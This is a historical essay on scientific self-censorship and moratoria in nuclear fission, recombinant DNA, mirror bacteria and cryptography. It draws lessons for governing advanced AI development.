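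On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord notes that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and that a secret project at the War Office followed immediately. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

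Weart thinks that Szilard's friends came very close to success and failed disastrously. He is more convincing about the failure than about how close they came. Three governments might have started later without the French paper, but the pact could not have hidden fission itself, which Germans had discovered and published. Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was the obvious next step. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, all thought of it within about a week of one another. The pact could probably have gained a few months of silence at most.

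### How self-censorship succeeded in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard and Albert Einstein had by then alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a small uranium committee. Szilard hoped the committee would deal with secrecy. He proposed paying young physicists who held back papers, because they had not yet established their reputations and would lose the most. But the committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

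In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When Anderson and Fermi found that carbon hardly absorbs neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, Szilard asked them to keep the finding secret too. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

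In May, Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting a new element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard implied in his reply that an official system for withholding papers was under way, which was not yet true, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

Szilard was persuading people one at a time, so he could not reach authors he had not heard of. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, of Berkeley, on the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen the work's connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

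Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to control publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and in early June he argued for censorship at a meeting of its research council, which made him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send his group any paper on fission before printing it. The reviewers released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

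Within a few weeks, the censorship of American fission research was complete, without any government involvement. As German troops pursued what was left of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

Fear of Germany explains much of the change, but Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's. It covered a single country, whose physicists published in a few journals, so a handful of editors could enforce it and no one had to trust a distant rival. It also came from a committee of the national academy, whereas only two refugees backed Szilard's plan, as far as the French knew.

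### What silence hid and what it gave away

The greatest success of this censorship seems to have been withholding the American measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. German physicists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

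Ord is less sure. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it. The Berkeley paper that caused such alarm also had little effect. Soviet physicists used it only three years later, after their spies told them why plutonium mattered. Secrecy also harmed America's friends, because the British, too, dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

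Soviet physicists also learned from what the Americans withheld. They noticed that well-known names had disappeared from American journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. In 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official technical history of the project. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem its editors had meant to leave out, and they removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, found the omission and learned that the problem was important.

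### From $15 million to $1.8 billion

Until late 1942 the American effort was small. Ord puts government spending at about $15 million for the first three years, from October 1939. Over the next three years it rose to about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans, and that year it used about 0.4% of the country's economic output.

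Most of this money went to factories. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and separating it from the rest, which is chemically identical, required the project's largest plants. All the scientific work made up about 8% of the cost, but the project could not have succeeded without its physicists, who were harder to find than money. However, the government owned the plants, the uranium and eventually the bombs, which journal editors had no power to delay.

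Scientists lost their say over nuclear policy before most of the spending on the bomb began. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that British scientists were advising their government on how to use an atomic bomb. Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not do the same, and gave nuclear policy to a small political committee. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because several of the physicists had thought much harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had.

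The army took over the project in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, who divided it into compartments so that people learned only what their own jobs required. A physicist who had misgivings could no longer easily find out who shared them, or what a colleague at another site was building. Groves disliked Szilard's unsolicited advice so much that he wanted to lock him up as a security risk, but the secretary of war stopped him.

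This secrecy also made dangerous ideas harder to check. In 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and correctly concluded that this could not happen, but nobody outside the project could examine their work. Ord compares this with a later calculation by American weapons scientists, who had more time and knew more about the reactions involved. They assumed that one ingredient of a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, but when they tested the bomb in 1954, it exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

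Secrecy failed to keep the information from the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted it. Soviet agents collected perhaps 10,000 pages on the British and American work. Soviet physicists knew more about the bomb than American voters and most American scientists did, and historians often estimate that the stolen material saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

The Americans knew little about Germany's programme. Many had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had given its own programme a low priority in 1942. Ord thinks some would have stopped work if they had known. He cautions that better information might also have spurred the Germans, who would very likely have expanded their programme in 1942 if they had understood how far the Americans had come.

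### The Franck Report

By 1945 the laboratory in Chicago had solved most of its main problems, so its scientists had time to think about the post-war world. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and the chemist James Franck were prominent among those who argued that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. If any country with the right materials could build a bomb, the United States would need international control more than secrecy.

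In May Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey took their case to James Byrnes, who advised the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic matters. They left frustrated. Byrnes saw the bomb as a way to satisfy Congress and intimidate Stalin, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. He told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. By 1945 the money spent had become an argument for using the bomb, whereas in 1940 scientists could have abandoned a line of research without embarrassing anyone.

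The Chicago group then wrote the Franck Report, issued in June. It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb without attacking a city, in the hope of avoiding a nuclear arms race. A panel of four scientists advising the government on the question (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton) considered various demonstrations and rejected the idea. "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," they wrote (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

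Szilard next organised a petition asking Truman to consider the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. He and 69 others signed the version of 17 July. It never reached the president, and Groves dismissed many of the signatories, by Ord's account. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at the weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had made up its mind long before.

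Politicians and generals made the final decision, but the profession was divided, and four of its most eminent members had advised them to go ahead. Fermi, who had given way to a majority of his colleagues in 1939, sat in 1945 on a panel that the government had picked, and the project's scientists had no way to vote on the panel's advice.

### Bohr's open world and the Baruch Plan

Bohr had been trying since 1944 to prevent an arms race through greater openness. He wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on joint control. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, which Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb* (2017) reproduces in part, he argued that states could judge each other's sincerity only once they began discussing what each would concede, so the allies could not wait for trust before making an offer.

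Churchill rejected the idea. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with it, but in September 1944 he and Churchill resolved to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. Ord thinks the West would have lost little by trying, since Soviet spies already knew so much, but he doesn't claim that the proposal would have prevented the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the proposal did not explain how anyone would check compliance or dispose of existing weapons. Bohr kept to the principle, and in 1950 he called for an "open world" in an open letter to the United Nations.

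A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the first detailed American plan in March 1946, and Oppenheimer led the experts who drafted it. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a state from diverting a civilian programme to weapons, so they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. States could run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

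This design made checking simpler. Inspectors would not have to work out why a government was enriching uranium, because no government would be allowed to enrich it. But the planners wrongly assumed they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

Truman's government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and he changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). In Baruch's version, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The process would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States had given up much and while the Americans could still pull out.

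Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, that each state punish violations under its own laws, and that the veto stay. The Americans wanted Soviet information before they surrendered their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed before they accepted much control. The veto drew more argument than this disagreement over the order of steps, but it probably mattered less, because the only real sanction against a great power was war.

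In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had mistrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda, and both continued their weapons programmes throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

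A milder plan might have gone further. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), which draws lessons about superintelligent AI from this history, suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The obvious example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments created in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. But it came too late to prevent the arms race Bohr had feared.

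### The Atomic Energy Act

At home, American scientists did better at first. In October 1945 a bill with military backing came before Congress, and former members of the Manhattan Project organised against it. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, and that secrecy would slow American science more than it slowed the Soviet Union. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which would have put atomic energy under civilian control and supported sharing scientific information about it. The American Physical Society credits the physicists' campaign with shaping the next half-century of science in government.

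They won on civilian control but lost much of what they wanted on openness. A spy case in February 1946 led Congress to change the bill's secrecy provisions. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed later that year, created a category of "restricted data" that covered all data on making atomic weapons or producing their fuel, unless the government had expressly released it. The maximum penalty for mishandling such data was death. The law did not make clear whether it applied to people who had never worked for the government and had worked out such data on their own.

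*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to show that any competent physicist could work out the bomb's principles from published sources. They had worked on radar during the war and knew nothing secret about the bomb. They succeeded, and the draft of their book even described implosion, which compresses the bomb's core until it explodes. The Nagasaki bomb worked this way, and the idea was still secret.

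They submitted the draft to the War Department. The officials who read it could not ask for a specific cut without confirming that the physicists had guessed correctly. Two scientists at Los Alamos advised the government to make no comment. Groves insisted on removing the section, and the group agreed. The book appeared without it in 1948 and attracted little notice. The government later asked a former student to explain his part in the book at a hearing on his security clearance.

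In 1940 physicists had submitted papers to colleagues who promised them eventual publication and credit. The officials who received the Pennsylvania group's papers made no such promise and could threaten prosecution. But the state's legal power had limits. When *The Progressive* prepared to publish its hydrogen bomb article in 1979, the government obtained a temporary ban but dropped the case before the courts had ruled on whether the law could apply to such work.

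### How much the scientists achieved

Szilard's campaign kept many results out of print. Katja Grace studied it in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* lists her conclusions. She thinks he probably slowed the German project, as far as anyone could have expected at the time, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. His secret patent achieved nothing, whether he meant it to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention.

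Ord credits the atomic scientists with remarkable foresight and some successes, but cannot say that they did good overall. Their technical work, which Soviet spies copied, helped cause the arms race they tried to prevent. He is more confident that individuals mattered. For example, Turner sent his plutonium paper to Szilard because Szilard had a reputation for worrying about secrecy.

In a report on the scientists and statesmen of the period, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that people who want to do that must make the decisions themselves. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) gives a similar account, in which politicians, generals and bureaucrats defeated Szilard and his allies. Lauro Langosco, who reviewed Burja and Lerangis's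 report in *Linkpost* (2022), accepted a weaker version of its conclusion, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with.

The weaker version fits the evidence better. Breit held no government power, yet he controlled what American physicists published about fission, because the editors and authors whose cooperation he needed belonged to his own profession. Bohr and Szilard failed when they needed something from presidents and generals, who did not depend on physicists' good opinion. Scientists could decide what to publish while publication was the main issue, but they had no comparable control over a weapon that belonged to the army.

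### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is probably who develops the technology. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build most AI and sell it widely. A physicist who objected in 1944 had only one possible employer, a government at war. AI researchers can move between firms or speak in public, which gives them more influence than the Manhattan Project's staff had. But AI companies are also harder to stop than a secret project, because they have many customers and nuclear energy had no market in the 1940s.

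Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote in 2021 that AI was more open than nuclear research had been, since researchers in many countries already knew its methods. That contrast has weakened now that leading laboratories treat so much of their work as a trade secret. Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI was easier to enter, too, which is still true for people who adapt published models but much less so for anyone who wants to train a frontier system.

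Other differences make AI harder to control. Nuclear tests are difficult to hide, and inspectors can watch the supply of uranium without disrupting much of the economy. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas the accidents that worry AI researchers can sound theoretical or fantastic. The Baruch Plan failed even with Hiroshima fresh in everybody's mind.

In some respects, conditions for coordination were worse in the 1940s. Ord observed in 2022 that the world was not then on the brink of total war, and that AI is not in itself a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of their own day knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, which would make an agreement easier to negotiate than it was for Baruch and Gromyko.

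But the nuclear powers eventually had a reason to slow down, and AI developers may not have one. Once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar point at which a better AI system would stop being worth having.

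## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976: a moratorium that held

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists publicly described a possible danger and asked laboratories everywhere to stop the experiments that might cause it. The physicists of 1939, by contrast, had kept experimenting while they argued about what to publish. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since the attempt to keep fission results out of print. This time nobody is known to have broken the agreement.

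### What gene splicing made possible

In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and Ronald Davis, a junior professor there, found an easy way to join DNA from unrelated species. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme, and a second enzyme seals the join. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA. By attaching a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, they can make as many copies of the gene as they like.

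In 1973, John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put frog DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Their experiment suggested that bacteria could manufacture medicines such as insulin (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

It also made an older worry more urgent. In 1971 Mertz had planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying tumour genes might escape and spread. Pollack contacted her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, who at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter. Mertz later made the recombinant molecules in a test tube and destroyed them without putting them into bacteria.

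Biologists also feared that they might accidentally give harmless bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had never learned the precautions microbiologists take. When Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, all turned out to have been exposed, though none had fallen ill.

Some scientists thought the precautions would do more harm than the experiments. At a meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for the lives the research could save.

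### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Boyer announced at a conference that he and Cohen had joined two drug-resistance plasmids and grown them in bacteria. The participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

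- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They advised caution, but no halt, for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would study the risks and write guidelines. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. An international meeting early in 1975 would review progress. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

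Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar and the rule it produced

About 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists. They had to decide whether to end the pause. Most agreed that research should resume, on the principle that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

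| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes, if the product seems harmless | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting unsorted DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
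| High | Adding antibiotic resistance to the more virulent human pathogens | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest containment level. Scientists were to keep deferring work with toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as well as growing potentially harmful products in volumes above ten litres.

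The most useful idea at the meeting was biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria so that any that escaped the laboratory would die. The participants agreed to give these safer strains to any researcher who wanted them. Bostrom later recommended the same openness about safety methods for AI.

The NIH turned the principles into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. For EK2, scientists had to alter the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains also had to pass feeding tests in animals.

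### Who complied, and how the rules loosened

The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research, so it could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its guidelines. An NIH advisory committee oversaw the system. Congress considered bills to regulate the field but passed none. Private companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that companies followed them voluntarily.

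Compliance was imperfect once laboratories were competing. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was trying to clone the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without realising that the difference mattered. Yi found that UCSF scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but went on working with the clones for some time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

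Boyer had by then co-founded a company, Genentech, which found a legal way round the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, because human DNA might contain unknown viral genes. Genentech had chemists build an artificial insulin gene instead. Since the chemists knew its whole sequence, the rules for natural DNA did not apply, and the gene could not bring in an unknown virus, which was the danger those rules were meant to prevent.

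The NIH began relaxing its rules for DNA from higher organisms in late 1978. Experience had revealed little danger, and biologists had learned that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so bacteria were unlikely to make working products from them. Over the next few years the NIH exempted some experiments from review and left more decisions to local bodies, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. Imperiale and Casadevall, who admire Asilomar, think its participants greatly overstated the risk. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and a seven-month pause in part of the field was a modest precaution.

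### Why the moratorium held

Berg had two advantages that Szilard lacked: his committee acted for the National Academy of Sciences, and the people best placed to do the forbidden experiments signed its letter. They included Cohen, who had the most useful plasmid, and Boyer, whose laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. A newcomer would probably have had to ask a signatory for materials. The signatories' control over materials would not have lasted long, because Mertz and Davis had made the technique so simple.

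A scientist also had little to gain from cheating. A secret experiment would have earned no credit, and publishing it would have revealed the violation to colleagues and the NIH. Scientists gave up little by waiting, because the letter halted only two types of experiment and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider them. Berg also didn't have to ask anyone to suppress a discovery, so the halt didn't violate the norm of common ownership that had made Fermi and Joliot reluctant.

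The commercial stakes were small but growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had signed. Some of Stanford's biochemists asked how this would look, and Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety talks. The moratorium survived partly because it did not interfere with the patent. If it had continued into the insulin race of 1977, it would have applied to scientists backed by companies and investors, and the UCSF affair suggests that some would have been tempted to break it.

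### What the scientists left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 Asilomar conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. He thought the ethics and politics of human engineering would obscure the technical discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. According to Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetic engineering, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained later that year that the conference had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications.

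Critics also suspect the scientists' motives. Berg later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). At an NIH hearing in 1976, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules for their own experiments, and asked for wider representation.

*Pathogen Security*, by contrast, counts it as a success that biologists avoided restrictive legislation, because guidelines are easier than laws to update as evidence comes in. The narrow agenda also helped the participants agree on containment in less than four days. They would hardly have settled the ethics of human engineering in that time. This is a good defence of the meeting as a way to set laboratory rules, but it doesn't answer Signer, who asked why the people doing the research should also decide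 which questions about it were worth asking.

Biological weapons were a more serious omission. Governments had already agreed to ban them in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, so the scientists had some reason to leave the matter to diplomats. But the convention had no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme anyway, where scientists used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The Berg letter had asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments of that sort. Soviet weapons scientists did not depend on NIH grants or need to publish, so neither of the pressures that had worked in California applied to them.

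Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state has been documented attacking another with a biological agent in the first fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention. That is reassuring about the use of such weapons, but the Soviet Union developed them in secret for years.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to repeat Berg's success with mirror bacteria, a danger that does not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, that viruses and predators might not attack it, and that most antibiotics would probably not work on it. It might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

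Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, say they began work on one around 2018 and now want such research to stop unless compelling evidence shows it is safe. According to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work towards mirror cells. By early 2026, several American funders had said they would not pay for such work, and the scientists behind the warning believed nobody was still trying to build a mirror cell.

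The campaign was one of the main subjects when about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. To address the old complaint about who attended, the organisers invited many younger researchers and people from other countries. Participants produced 27 statements, called entreaties. Each needed at least 30 named supporters, so it could be published without the agreement of the other participants. One asked scientists not to create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

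Mirror bacteria are in some ways an easier case than recombinant DNA. They are probably at least ten years away, so few people have to give up work in progress. They also seem to offer little benefit to anyone, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governments have also begun to help. In July 2026 the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund, under a policy due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

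It is hard to decide where research towards mirror life should stop. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down, but the techniques for making them also bring a mirror cell closer. Ireland gives the example of the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert he interviewed, would rather nobody built one, but could accept its use outside cells if scientists went no further. The Berg letter named experiments any biologist could recognise, whereas a rule against working towards mirror life has to cover many steps that are each harmless and often profitable.

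A ban would also have to last much longer than seven months. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that progress could cut the cost of making mirror life, "increasing the range of actors who might attempt" it, according to BBC Science Focus. Funders also have less control over research than they did. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of a Singapore meeting on the subject, notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the funding restrictions do not cover private research. Scientists cannot test the worst fears directly without making the organism, but they can check parts of the argument, such as whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules. Fady's organisation has drawn up a list of such experiments.

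The scientists who knew most about mirror cells have so far persuaded one another to stop. That is an achievement, but they have not yet had to restrain anyone who stood to gain from continuing.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have also met at Asilomar, at a 2017 conference that produced a list of principles for their field. It may be more useful to borrow the biologists' scale of precautions, which lets most work continue and tightens the rules as the danger grows. In 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the levels biologists use for dangerous organisms. But AI developers have nothing as good as the crippled bacterium, because a stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original.

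The biologists could also relax their rules because each uneventful year of experiments was evidence that the next would be safe. A safe year with current AI models is weaker evidence about future models, which may have abilities that current ones lack.

Critics doubt that self-regulation suits a commercial technology. Inf'OGM argues that private companies, which rarely made financial demands on such research in 1975, are becoming omnipresent in both biotechnology and digital technology. Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technology at RAND Europe, a research institute, told Ireland that many scientists and officials first thought self-regulation of mirror biology might be enough, but that many of the experts changed their minds after she took them through scenarios of how it could go wrong. She named AI as a field where society is already "playing catch-up". An interviewee in Michigan Public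 (2025) doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again even in genetics, because the tools are now so cheap and widespread.

That last objection applies less to frontier AI, which still requires enormous computing power. The number of laboratories that would have to agree may be no larger than it was in 1974. But those laboratories would be giving up revenue as well as papers, and they can work in secret for years. The people calling for a slowdown in 2026 also have no equivalent of the NIH, which could withhold funding that nearly every laboratory needed. For AI companies, the nearest substitutes are advanced chips and permission to operate, and governments control both far more than scientists do.

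## Cryptography, 1977 to 1985: a settlement between open science and the state

Academic cryptographers could not leave military questions to diplomats, as the biologists at Asilomar could. Cryptography, the science of making codes, had long been almost entirely government work. In the United States it was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When university researchers entered the field in the 1970s, the agency tried to control what they published.

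### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

People who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need copies of the same secret key, delivered safely in advance. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can write to each other in secret.

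Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), soon found a practical version, called RSA. In a toy example, the recipient publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps a third number, 7, private. To send the message 4, someone raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. An eavesdropper could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. But nobody knew how to factor the product of two primes, each a hundred digits long, in a reasonable time.

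A declassified internal NSA history records that government cryptologists had discovered the RSA technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the government feared foreign states would adopt codes the NSA could not easily break, notice that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that helped them break American codes. Code machines stay in use for decades, and the NSA was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

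But businesses needed codes too. In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM to secure its cash machines. The NSA had found that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of American defence firms, so it helped IBM develop a public encryption standard, while trying to keep it weak enough to break. The agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left an attacker 256 times fewer possible keys to try than 64 bits would have. Hellman campaigned against the shorter key, and by 1977 he and the agency already distrusted each other.

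### Letters, secrecy orders and grants

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on information theory. He warned that papers on cryptography might break arms export rules, which covered technical data as well as weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to the agency's history, he had been pressing the idea internally and then acted on his own. A Senate committee also concluded that the letter was a personal initiative.

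Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but added that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Hellman then presented two graduate students' papers for them, with them beside him on stage, because a professor could more easily survive a long court case (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 the Justice Department advised in a nonbinding memorandum that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

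Hellman had earlier tried to prevent a conflict by asking NSA staff which research areas to avoid, but they would not tell him. The agency's secrecy therefore kept even a willing researcher from cooperating.

Patent law gave the government stronger powers. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and gave no reason. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler and learned from their lawyers that the NSA was behind it. After protests in the press, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

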